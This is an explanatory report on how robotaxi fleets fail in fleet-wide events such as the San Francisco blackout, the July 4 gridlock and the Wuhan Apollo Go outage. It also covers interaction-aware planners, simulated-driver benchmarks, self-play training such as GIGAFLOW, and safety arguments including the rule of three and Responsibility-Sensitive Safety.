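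For example, suppose car A has permission to go, but car B is blocking it and is hundredth in the queue. Answering A achieves nothing, and A may need another answer later. If wasted answers reduce the useful ones from eight a minute to six, 240 cars are waiting after an hour, and the last will wait 40 minutes. Answering B first would have freed both cars. Staff can do that only if they can see which car is blocking which, and Smith suspects this is difficult in a system that treats each car as independent.

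### A rule that works for one car

Asking for confirmation is a sensible rule for a single car, because it takes only a few seconds and may prevent the car from driving into cross traffic. Waymo says it introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. A test of one car at one dark signal would have revealed no problem, because someone would have answered promptly.

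The rule becomes risky when a single event causes many cars to send requests at the same time, because planning for ordinary variation gives little protection against an event that affects the whole fleet. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 800 cars each send a request every 200 minutes on average, at unrelated times. The staff receive about 240 requests an hour, and chance will rarely push that above 290, so a staff that can answer 480 has ample spare capacity. But if a blackout makes every car send a request once every 80 minutes, the staff receive 600 an hour, which is 120 more than they can answer.

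It is hard to tell how far Waymo's actual staff were from keeping up with requests. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). If each works 40 hours a week, an average of about 17 are on duty at a time. If the 7,000 crossings were spread evenly over 11 hours, there were about 11 a minute. Seventeen people who each took a minute per request could have handled that rate, but not a much higher peak or many additional requests from other cities.

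If all 70 were on duty at once, a staff shortage is a less convincing explanation, and it is more likely that requests were handled slowly or in a poor order. Waymo could settle this by publishing how many requests it received per minute and how long each car waited.

### Software or management?

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that several experts suspected early on that the blackout had cut the cellular connection between the cars and the remote staff. In a later filing, Waymo attributed the delays to the volume of requests and didn't mention lost contact.

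Koopman told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a failure of the cars' software. He said Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once, and he thought it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. In the invented example, 30 cars are waiting after 15 minutes and 110 after 55, so suspending service earlier would have left far fewer cars to clear.

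Some evidence for his view predates the outage. On June 8, 2025, San Francisco's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. During the blackout, dispatchers made 31 calls to the same hotline, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

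The software also contributed to the queue of requests, because it determined when a car needed help from staff. More staff or fewer requests would have shortened the queue, and Waymo's main changes address the number of requests. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and should let them cross dark signals with fewer requests. An alert also warns the company when such requests suddenly increase.

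If this halved the ten requests a minute in the example, the staff could answer them all. But the cars would also cross more intersections without a person checking, and in a blackout police officers direct traffic at some of them. Waymo's November 2026 recall covered intersections where people direct traffic by hand, so the software may still need help at some intersections during an outage.

Waymo also told the city's supervisors that it had created a kind of triage for operational problems, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. This is close to what Smith thought might be missing, but the company has not described how the triage works or whether it can identify the car that is holding up the others.

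### What the city found

The city identified 42 separate incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Calls to 911 rose by about 43 percent that day, too little to explain a sevenfold rise in these incidents. A quarter of the 42 reports mentioned more than one vehicle.

The most serious documented delay was to the ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Stationary Waymos also blocked public transit in seven incidents, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The city says its count is too low because its staff were busy with the emergency, and that it can't fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the blackout.

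The car at the substation had stopped by 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog probably didn't cause the stop. The fire or the traffic around it may have caused it. A faster queue therefore might not have helped the firefighters there.

Waymo at first treated the data on stops as confidential, then released the totals in January. At the March hearing it still would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size. Waymo told them that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue requiring new rules. But a staff large enough for 800 cars may be too small for 3,000, even if every car drives exactly as before.

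### The gridlock of July 4, 2026

The next major disruption came when more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for the Fourth of July fireworks. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that Waymo had prepared by sending an employee to the city's emergency center, agreeing to limit where people could order rides, and having a team ready to take manual control of stuck cars.

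Reports of stalled Waymos still reached the center more than two hours before the show began. Several cars ran out of battery in traffic that also kept tow trucks from reaching them, and clearing them took two hours. After the show, some drivers sat behind Waymos for more than three hours. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, puts the number involved at around a dozen, but KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 got stuck in the event's only parking area.

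Much of this blocking resulted from interaction. Crowds and unexpected road closures slowed the cars, the delay drained their batteries, and the cars with dead batteries then prolonged the delay. Cars also held up the cars behind them. The president of the firefighters' union told KQED that when the first Waymo in a line doesn't know what to do, the rest get stuck too.

Waymo accepts that its cars added to the congestion but says there were several causes. Nobody has published an estimate of how bad the traffic would have been without the robotaxis. The city could compare how long the area took to empty with how long it took after the same event in earlier years, when there were fewer robotaxis, adjusting for differences in crowds and road closures.

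The gridlock tested Waymo's wider promise to respond better to emergencies, and the result was poor. It did not test the blackout update, because the cars had trouble with crowds and closed roads, not dark signals. Planning and extra staff were in place this time, but they helped little once the staff could not reach the cars. On July 8, the head of NHTSA wrote that the agency had found "a clear pattern" of automated vehicles interfering with emergency workers.

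Heavy rain on November 18, 2026 provided another partial test. Waymos blocked traffic at several flooded places in San Francisco, and the company paused service around 11 a.m., according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (2026) compares this with the December outage, but the reports describe only a few stuck cars. Waymo may have reacted sooner, or the flooding may simply have affected fewer cars. Knowing when the first car got stuck would help to show which explanation is right.

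Testing the update directly would need another large outage or a realistic drill. After the blackout, Koopman suggested holding mock disasters at Waymo's test sites and inviting city officials. Waymo could also run the recordings from December 20 through the new software and count how many requests it still sends. That would not show whether the cars block each other, because cars that wait less would meet different traffic than the recordings show.

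### One hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports that Apollo Go robotaxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, and the police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

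One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, with trucks speeding past on both sides, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. He couldn't reach anyone with the car's emergency button. The car then drove itself to the shoulder, but he still didn't dare get out. Police said nobody was hurt.

Reports conflict on why the cars stopped in Wuhan. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary, says they lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a programmed stop on the spot. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, which cites Nikkei Asia and Reuters, says a preliminary inquiry blamed a Baidu engineer who had reportedly, without authorization, told moving cars to stop so that they could collect data.

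Customer service told passengers that the network was at fault, which supports the first explanation, though support staff may not have known the real cause. The car that later drove to the shoulder had evidently not broken down mechanically, which fits either explanation. Investigators were due to finish their report by the end of May. In September, 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had resumed service in some outlying districts but had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

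Under either explanation, the Wuhan cars first stopped because of a fault they shared. A single Apollo Go car would also have stopped, because it would have lost contact or obeyed the command. In San Francisco, a single Waymo at a dark signal would probably have received an answer from remote staff and driven on. More remote staff could have shortened the queue there, but they could not have guided any Wuhan cars that had lost contact.

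In Wuhan, the interaction with human drivers came after the robotaxis had stopped. The stopped cars caused jams, and 凤凰网 reports that several drivers behind them could not brake in time and hit them. Passengers looking for help also seem to have overwhelmed the support line, similar to how dispatchers' calls went unanswered in San Francisco.

Human drivers rarely all fail at once, because they differ. Suppose each of 800 drivers has a 2 percent chance of freezing on a given day, independently of the others. About 16 will freeze on a typical day, and it will almost never be more than 40. Now suppose 800 identical cars depend on a service that has a 2 percent chance of failing each day, and that all of them stop when it does. The average is still 16 stopped cars a day, but no cars stop on most days and all 800 stop about once every 50 days. A city can cope with 16 stopped cars every day much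 more easily than with 800 on one evening.

This also limits what testing more cars can show. Watching 800 cars that share one service for a day gives only one chance to see the service fail, whereas watching 800 independent drivers gives 800 chances to see someone freeze. An operator could learn more by cutting the connection on a test track. According to 凤凰网, a draft Chinese safety standard completed in June 2026 would require a car to handle the situation reasonably by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

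China's regulators also stopped issuing new permits for automated vehicles after the Baidu outage, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The pause affected other companies too, but two of Baidu's rivals said their existing services were running normally.

### Empty cars in an Atlanta cul-de-sac

In May 2026, residents of Atlanta's Buckhead neighborhood complained that empty Waymos had been driving in and out of their dead-end streets for about two weeks. According to Fox News' *Swarm of empty, driverless Waymos overrun Atlanta neighborhood*, one resident said that about 50 had come through between 6 and 7 one morning, on a street where children were waiting for the school bus. When a neighbor tried to block the entrance to one cul-de-sac, several cars backed up on the street.

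Waymo did not disclose the cause. It said that it positions cars in busy areas to respond quickly to demand, and that it had worked with its fleet partner "to address this routing behavior". The company did not specify what that behavior was or how many cars it affected, according to FOX 5 Atlanta.

The cause could have been a shared fault, such as a map that wrongly marked the street as a good place to wait. A single Waymo would also have driven there, but the neighbors might not have noticed. A test driver following it would have seen it enter a quiet street, turn around correctly and leave.

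The crowding could also have resulted from interaction between the cars, even if they didn't learn their routes together. For example, the dispatching software might estimate a four-minute wait for a passenger near Battleview Drive and a five-minute wait elsewhere. If it considered each car separately, it would send all 50 to Battleview Drive, where they would compete for the same few passengers and wait much longer than four minutes. Software that counted the cars already on their way would spread them out.

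The backup at the blocked entrance is easier to classify than the weeks of circling before it. One car that could not get in would have been a minor obstruction, but others kept arriving behind it. Waymo's dispatch records would show whether the software had given every circling car the same destination, and whether it accounted for the cars already there.

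## Predicting the human driver, in planning and in simulated tests

Software that plans a lane change may predict what nearby drivers will do without accounting for how the car's own move will affect them, just as dispatching software may ignore the other cars in a fleet.

Engineers need models of how human drivers respond to an automated vehicle. The car uses one to choose its maneuvers, and the simulator uses another to test the car. Some approval rules accept the simulator's results as evidence. If both models contain the same error, the engineers may never notice it, because the simulated drivers will behave as the car's model predicts.

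### Planning around a driver's response

In the simplest method, the software forecasts where each nearby car will go, then plans a path that stays clear of them all. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes the automated car overly conservative, because the forecasts stay the same whatever it does. In dense traffic, a gap may open only after another driver sees the automated car starting to move over.

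In 2016, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published an influential alternative in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. Their planner assumes that the other driver will respond to the car's plan in whatever way suits that driver best. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) sets out the method as one optimization nested inside another. In simplified notation:

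*h\**(*a*) = the response *h* that maximizes *H*(*s*, *a*, *h*)

*a\** = the plan *a* that maximizes *C*(*s*, *a*, *h\**(*a*))

Here *s* is the current traffic situation, *a* is the car's plan for the next few seconds, and *h* is what the human driver does. *H* and *C* score the outcome for the human and the car. The first line finds the driver's best response to a given plan. The second compares the car's plans, assuming the driver will make the best response to each.

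Suppose an automated car can either wait or move into a lane just ahead of another driver. For the car, waiting is worth 2, getting into the lane is worth 5, and a crash is worth minus 1,000. If the car moves over, the driver can brake, which is worth minus 1 to the driver, or keep going and crash, which is worth minus 100. The planner predicts that the driver will brake, so it moves the car over. A planner with a fixed forecast that the driver will keep going would make the car wait.

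Some of the resulting behavior looks like communication, although nobody programmed it to be. In one test at a junction, Sadigh and colleagues rewarded the car when the human driver crossed first. The car edged backward, which made the modeled driver more willing to go. In another test, the car moved in front of a driver to slow the driver down. The planner produced this maneuver, but the researchers had chosen the goal. According to *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, they gave the car a penalty that grew with the square of the human's speed.

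How far ahead a planner looks also affects how the car behaves toward other drivers. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), a car with a short planning horizon tried to overtake a slower driver but accelerated, then braked and stayed behind. A version with an added long-term planner got past. In one variant, the car first drove up close behind the other driver, who could move over to let it pass. If the driver stayed in the lane, the car changed lanes itself. Tailgating works in the model when the other driver prefers to get out of the way, but a real driver might brake instead.

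### When the driver does not respond as expected

Sadigh's method gives the modeled driver the car's whole plan in advance. A real driver sees only the start of the maneuver and has to guess the rest, as in the freeway merge. The driver may also be looking elsewhere. In the lane-change example, moving over is better than waiting only if the chance that the driver fails to brake is below about 1 in 335. A planner that treats the driver's best response as certain sets that chance to zero.

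*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) reused the nested optimization, but it was too demanding to compute for several people at once. Each automated car therefore calculated its influence on one human driver and treated everyone else's actions as fixed. This leaves out the reaction of a driver two cars back, who has to brake harder than the first.

Distelzweig and colleagues tried to make this kind of planning safer by allowing confidence in the car's model to fall. Their software starts with several possible paths for each vehicle, then goes through the vehicles in turn, giving more weight to paths that score well against what the others will probably do. After each round, it multiplies the weight of a path with score *R* by *e*^(*cR*), where *c* is the confidence that a particular driver is playing the game as modeled.

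The car updates *c* by comparing the driver's actual movement with two forecasts, one from the game and one from an ordinary prediction model. Suppose *c* starts at 0.5 and the movement is four times as likely under the ordinary forecast as under the game's. Bayes' rule lowers *c* to 0.2, and a second such observation lowers it to about 0.06. A path with a score of 1 then gains only 6 percent in weight per round, compared with 172 percent at full confidence, so the car has almost returned to predicting first and planning afterward.

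In simulated lane changes that required a lot of interaction, this planner scored 11 percent higher than the best earlier ones. The confidence check should help with a driver who behaves oddly, but it only measures which of two forecasts is better. If drivers across a city have changed their habits, both forecasts may be wrong, because the ordinary prediction model also learned from past driving.

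Learning causes a deeper problem for the nested optimization, because the modeled driver has no memory. If people learn to keep going when a car using this method edges toward their lane, the planner will still predict that they will brake. Engineers could refit the modeled driver's scores to newer recordings, but only after people's habits had changed.

### Trying the planner on people

Researchers have seldom tested these planners with human drivers. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports that the study introducing Sadigh's planner had eight participants, who drove in a simulator while either attentive or distracted. The analysis mostly examined averaged paths by eye, and also counted how often people yielded. Even one of the most thorough later studies of a similar planner, with 24 participants,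 gave each person only three encounters.

Scarì and colleagues propose evaluating such planners in four areas:

| Area | What it covers | Measure in their own test |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction effect | How the encounter affects the driver | Perceived safety |
| Interaction perception | What the driver thinks of the other car | Ratings such as aggressive or predictable |
| Interaction effort | How demanding the encounter is | Workload |
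| Interaction ability | What the automated car can accomplish | Merging success |

They applied this to Sadigh's planner in a simulated highway merge, using merges between two human drivers as the baseline. Measuring all four areas revealed differences in the drivers' experience that measuring technical performance alone could miss. For example, a car might merge successfully every time because it frightens other drivers into braking.

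The baseline matters because merging is stressful with human drivers too. But to detect learning, researchers would have to bring the same people back over several weeks. If the car merged successfully more often over that time, people might have come to understand it. If it succeeded less often while people felt safer, they might have learned that they could safely refuse to let it in.

### One cut-in, three simulated tests

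Companies can't try every software change on hundreds of people, so they rely heavily on simulation. Suppose a recording shows an automated vehicle staying in its lane while a van in the next lane drives at a steady 15 meters per second. Engineers want to test new software that would make the vehicle cut in 20 meters ahead of the van at 12 meters per second. They can simulate the van in three ways.

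| Test | What the van does | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Repeats its recorded movement | The vehicle can stay clear of a driver who never reacts |
| Closed-loop simulation with learned drivers | Reacts as drivers in the recordings tended to | The vehicle can cope with people like those recorded |
| Self-play | Uses the same policy as the tested vehicle | Copies of the policy can work out who goes first |

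In log replay, the van keeps going at 15 meters per second and hits the tested vehicle from behind after 6.7 seconds. A real driver would almost certainly have slowed down, so engineers learn little about the new software from the crash. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the rules for a public simulation contest, says developers need simulated drivers that react, because replayed vehicles can't.

Log replay can also make bad software look good. Suppose the older software signaled early and the van's driver slowed to let the automated vehicle in. The van will slow in the replay even if the new software never signals. The method is still useful for checking whether software detects objects correctly, and for short tests in which the vehicle stays close to its recorded path.

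Closed-loop simulation lets the van react, but the quality of the reaction varies. Many simulators use the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) note in *When Planners Meet Reality* that drivers simulated this way cannot react to vehicles in adjacent lanes. The van would ignore the tested vehicle's signal and its drift toward the line, and brake only once the vehicle was in front, so the test would include no negotiation.

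Simulated drivers trained on recordings can behave more realistically than formula-based ones. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), the trained drivers yielded at a junction, changed lanes and adjusted their turns to avoid conflicts, while the formula-based drivers forced their way through. Replacing the formula-based drivers with trained ones lowered one rule-based planner's score from 72.4 to 70.8 on one set of scenarios and from 62.3 to 57.5 on another. Hagedorn and colleagues found that the simpler drivers generally made planners look better than they were, and that the ranking of planners changed with more realistic drivers.

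Part of that change may come from how planners are scored. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) points out that some scores reward a planner for staying close to what the human driver did in the recording. As the surrounding traffic reacts more, the recorded path becomes harder to follow, so a planner can lose points even when it drives well.

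Learned driver models also perform worse around a vehicle they did not learn with. In *AutoWorld*, Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026) first let their model control every vehicle, then had an outside planner control one. Time spent off the road rose from 5.9 percent to 12.7 percent with a rule-based planner and 13.3 percent with a learned one. The planners' own driving may account for some of this increase. But researchers usually report error rates from simulations where the model controls every vehicle, while a company testing new software always has an outside planner controlling one.

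### How Waymo scores realism

Waymo's benchmark is the most widely used measure of whether simulated drivers behave like people. Each test starts with one second of recorded traffic. The simulator then produces 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds, for up to 128 road users, according to *TerraZero* (2026).

The score depends on how likely the recorded future would be if the simulated ones were a fair sample of what could happen. If 75 percent of a car's simulated speeds fall in the same range as its recorded speed, that speed gets a likelihood of 0.75. The benchmark repeats this for acceleration, turning, distance to other road users, time to collision, collisions, distance to the road edge, leaving the road and running red lights. The overall realism score is a weighted average of the results.

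The best systems now have very similar scores. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues list nine that score between 0.7731 and 0.7865, with their own the highest. By comparison, simulated road users that keep a constant velocity score 0.3985, according to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026). According to Waymo's *Challenges*, there is no formal contest in 2026, but researchers can still submit results to the leaderboards.

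These scores are hard to interpret because a perfect simulator would not score 1. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse submitted 32 copies of the recorded movements and scored 0.820 on a set of recordings without collisions or off-road driving. Random driving scored 0.454. On that scale, the leading systems seem to have little room left to improve.

But Cornelisse also found that the score can penalize good driving. Half of the score depends on collisions and leaving the road, and the recordings contain labeling errors. In a sample of 5,000 scenarios, 4.2 percent of the recorded paths appeared to include a collision and 16.3 percent appeared to leave the road, though nearly all the collisions were probably false. A simulated driver that copied every human movement but never crashed or left the road scored 0.72, which would have put it 35th out of 36 on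 the leaderboard.

For the cut-in, the score's most serious weakness is that it ignores timing. A van that brakes in response to the tested vehicle moving over can have the same mix of speeds over eight seconds as one that brakes three seconds earlier for no reason. The benchmark also includes distances between vehicles, which would differ somewhat between the two cases, but it pools those over time too.

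The benchmark also doesn't check how simulated people respond to a new kind of automated vehicle. Its rules require the vehicle's model to be separate from everyone else's, so that engineers could in principle swap in new software. But the benchmark scores the simulated vehicle, like every other road user, on how closely it imitates its recorded driving. No recording exists of how the people nearby would have reacted if the vehicle had driven differently.

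### GIGAFLOW and the limits of self-play

Self-play does not require recordings. Copies of a policy drive among one another in simulation while reinforcement learning improves the policy, so the other drivers it encounters improve too.

The largest demonstration is Apple's GIGAFLOW, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. The simulated vehicles drove 1.6 billion kilometers, or about 9,500 years of continuous driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Up to 150 road users shared each simulated town. They all used one neural network, but the researchers gave each a different mix of rewards, so some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. Each vehicle had to cope with the others without access to their goals or rewards.

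The policy beat the best specialized systems on three established benchmarks without using any human driving data. On one, based on Waymo recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each collision and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because a simulated driver swerved into the vehicle or because the scenario began with two road users already overlapping.

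The paper describes these as tests among human drivers, which is misleading because variants of the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other vehicles. The maps and starting positions came from real recordings, and in the Waymo scenarios the other vehicles also followed the recorded paths, but at speeds set by the model. The results are strong evidence that the policy can handle unfamiliar maps and clumsy simulated drivers, but much weaker evidence that it can handle human drivers.

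GIGAFLOW's best-known result is that a vehicle drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million kilometers, between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometers per police-reported crash. In GIGAFLOW's test, however, every vehicle used the trained policy with rewards that prioritized safety, and the researchers reduced the random disturbances in the vehicles' movement. The result therefore measures how well careful copies of the policy avoid incidents with one another, and a policy that does this very well can still misjudge a human driver. GIGAFLOW scored 0.62 on an earlier version of Waymo's realism benchmark.

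A later attempt to follow the same approach shows that the copies can agree on the wrong rule. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, then set up 63 encounters between a vehicle on a main road and one on a side road with a yield line. There were no collisions, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59 percent of the encounters, and hiding the yield lines changed who yielded in only one. The vehicles had learned to resolve each encounter without using the rule that human drivers in Tartu would expect them to follow.

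Some of the policy's other behaviors also depended on cooperative drivers. It would pull out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching in the opposite lane. When it met a differently programmed driver in a standard benchmark, both braked and neither moved out of the way. At some red lights, it avoided the penalty by crossing into the oncoming lane, which the simulated stop line did not reach.

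Sisask and colleagues' results show that a driving policy can have zero collisions in self-play and still follow a convention that would be dangerous among people. They don't show that GIGAFLOW has the same faults, since it had almost no stop-sign violations on the same benchmark. Sisask and colleagues also used networks about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and gave no penalty for crossing a yield line.

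### Adding a little human driving

One remedy is to keep self-play but train the policy to stay closer to human habits. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) first trained a small model to imitate 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They then trained a second policy by self-play and penalized it for actions the first model would be unlikely to take.

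Against replayed human traffic, the policy was at fault for a collision in 0.7 percent of scenarios, down from 2.1 percent. The version with human data also drove less hurriedly than pure self-play, averaging 6.4 seconds to finish a scenario instead of 3.8, and left more room for others. Its realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725.

Driving that scores as more humanlike isn't necessarily safer. A system trained only to imitate people, using 52 days of recordings, had the highest realism score in the study, 0.755, but it caused collisions in 1.6 percent of scenarios, more than twice as often as the policy that used 30 minutes of human data.

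The study also shows how much a result depends on the partners used in training. Policies trained directly against replayed traffic became good at dealing with drivers who never react, and they caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 percent of replay tests, the best result of all. The figure rose to between 0.8 and 1.2 percent when they drove among copies of themselves.

Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that neither replays nor formula-based drivers are people, and say they don't know how well these results carry over to real roads. In the 200 scenarios with the most difficult interactions, the rate of at-fault collisions was still 2.1 to 2.8 percent. Some of those collisions may have been unavoidable because a replayed car cut in abruptly.

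### Why matching the average is not enough

Suppose that in recordings, 70 percent of drivers let another car in when it signals. Two simulators reproduce this figure. In the first, every driver has a 70 percent chance of yielding each time. In the second, 70 percent of drivers always yield and 30 percent never do.

Now engineers test software that asks the same driver a second time if the first request fails. In the first simulator, the car gets in 91 percent of the time, because 70 percent of the drivers who refuse the first request yield to the second. In the second simulator, it still gets in only 70 percent of the time. Recordings in which cars ask only once can't show which simulator is right, and both would get the same realism score based on those recordings.

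More detailed recordings could settle that question, but they can't show how drivers' behavior will change as they learn. Drivers may yield to a car that edges over because human drivers who do this usually keep coming. If a large robotaxi fleet edges over more often but always backs off, drivers will learn to interpret the same movement differently. A year later, perhaps only 40 percent will yield to it, while a simulator that perfectly matches the old recordings will still predict that 70 percent do.

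Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that past behavior is a poor guide to the effects of a new government policy because people change their behavior in response to it. An automated vehicle's software is like the policy in Lucas's argument, and it can change every few weeks.

Rahmani and colleagues found that researchers lack the long-term data needed to model mutual adaptation. They also observe that earlier surveys had not addressed whether a simulation stays valid when the tested vehicle behaves differently than it did in the recording. Short recordings like Waymo's don't provide the missing long-term data unless someone links a driver's first encounter with a robotaxi to later ones.

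### Partners from outside the training group

Hammond and colleagues tested how conventions can clash by giving language models the yielding customs of either the United States or India. Models with different conventions failed to coordinate in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for base models without these conventions.

The base models may have done better because they already shared the same habits, not because they were better at coordinating. All the models are old, and newer ones might detect the mismatch and adjust. They were also language models, not driving software, so their failure rate is not evidence of how often robotaxis would fail. The test design is still useful because it separates the ability to follow a convention from the ability to deal with someone who follows a different one.

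Self-play benchmarks could use the same idea. Suppose a company trains ten policies separately. At narrow gaps, five learn that the vehicle on the wider side goes first, and five learn the reverse. Each policy does perfectly with its own copies, so a driving test with only copies would not reveal the conflict. If the company tests every policy with every other, 25 of the 45 pairs disagree.

Varying the rewards, as GIGAFLOW did, provides some protection, but those simulated drivers all trained together and may share conventions that other drivers don't. Unusual partners also show how much a careful vehicle's safety depends on the other vehicle. In the training runs by Sisask and colleagues, 49 percent of collisions involved a vehicle whose reward gave very little weight to avoiding collisions, although such vehicles would be expected in only about 19 percent of pairs. The other vehicle's caution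 made little difference.

A good set of test partners would therefore include policies from other developers, drivers modeled on different cities, and drivers who are distracted or in a hurry. Engineers should keep some of them out of training. The set should also include simulated drivers who learn, so that engineers can compare the first encounter with the twentieth and the hundredth. If the tested vehicle gets into the lane 70 percent of the time at first but only 40 percent after a hundred encounters, the engineers have found a possible problem that they would have missed by testing a single encounter.

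The learning rules in such a test would be guesses, since the data to fit them don't exist. Engineers could try several, from drivers who quickly exploit any weakness to drivers who hardly change. If the software performs well with all of them, its safety depends less on which guess is right. If it performs well with only some, engineers will know which differences in learning to measure in weekly driving-simulator sessions with the same people.

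## Approving and monitoring automated vehicles when traffic adapts

Tests before release can only estimate how people will learn to treat an automated vehicle. Regulators have to decide whether to allow the vehicle on the road, and then whether the evidence they relied on is still valid as traffic changes.

### The rule of three

The most direct evidence of safety is a long record without a death. Suppose deaths happen independently at a constant rate of *λ* per mile. The chance of no deaths in *n* miles is *e*^(−*λn*), which falls to 5 percent when *λn* is about 3. If a vehicle drives *n* miles without a death, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that its death rate is below 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

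Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.10 people per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026). An automated vehicle would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show that its fatality rate is lower. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99, which would raise the requirement to about 303 million miles.

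Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, but its cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes, in San Francisco and in Tempe, Arizona. In both, someone else ran into the Waymo. With two deaths, the upper bound on the death rate is 6.3/*n*, or 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the national rate. Waymo may well be much safer than that, but deaths are too rare to show it yet. Its large reduction in injury crashes is better evidence.

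### When old miles stop counting

The rule of three assumes that the rate stays constant. Suppose a company has driven 273 million miles without a death but replaced its braking software 50 million miles ago. If the earlier miles are no guide to the new software, only the last 50 million count, and the upper bound rises from 1.10 to 6 deaths per 100 million miles. Most updates change much less than this, so restarting the count each time would be wasteful. But a company that keeps counting the old miles needs some other reason to believe that they still apply.

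The same arithmetic applies if other drivers have changed their behavior. If people began cutting in more closely 50 million miles ago, the earlier miles were driven in easier traffic. A company knows when it updated its software, but it can discover a change in people's driving habits only by measuring those habits.

Fleet growth causes a different problem, because miles may be the wrong unit to count. A blackout affects every car in a city at once, so each blackout is a single trial. If a fleet gets through ten blackouts without blocking the streets, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance that it blocks them in the next one is still 26 percent, however many miles the cars drove. Even that bound applies only if the fleet has not outgrown its remote staff, as Waymo's may have done before the San Francisco outage.

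### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems, proposed a way to assess safety without relying only on miles driven. Under their approach, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), engineers prove that a vehicle's planned actions always obey certain rules. The rules define who is responsible for a crash, so a vehicle that always follows them is never at fault.

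One rule sets the minimum following distance:

*d* = *vᵣρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*vᵣ* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *v_f*²/2*B*

Here *vᵣ* is the speed of the rear car and *v_f* the speed of the front car. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as *B*. The rear car speeds up at rate *a* during its response time *ρ*, then brakes at *b* or harder. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

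Suppose both cars are traveling at 15 meters per second (34 mph). The response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 meters per second squared, *b* is 4 and *B* is 8. The rear car covers 7.75 meters before it brakes and 32 meters while braking, and the front car needs 14.1 meters to stop. The minimum distance is therefore 7.75 + 32 − 14.1, or about 25.7 meters.

RSS assumes that other people also stay within limits. For example, it assumes that the driver in front never brakes harder than *B* and that drivers alongside don't swerve faster than a set rate. If engineers set *B* at 6 meters per second squared, the minimum distance drops to 21 meters, and a front car that brakes at 8 could then cause a collision.

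The vehicle also has to allow for some bad driving by others. It must yield when someone else takes its right of way, be careful where its view is blocked, and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

### Never at fault, but still involved

A vehicle can follow all these rules and still contribute to harm. Suppose another car, traveling at the same speed as the automated vehicle in the example, cuts in 20 meters ahead of it. The gap is now too short, so after its response time the automated vehicle must brake at 4 meters per second squared or harder. It restores a safe distance in about a third of a second and slows by about 1.3 meters per second.

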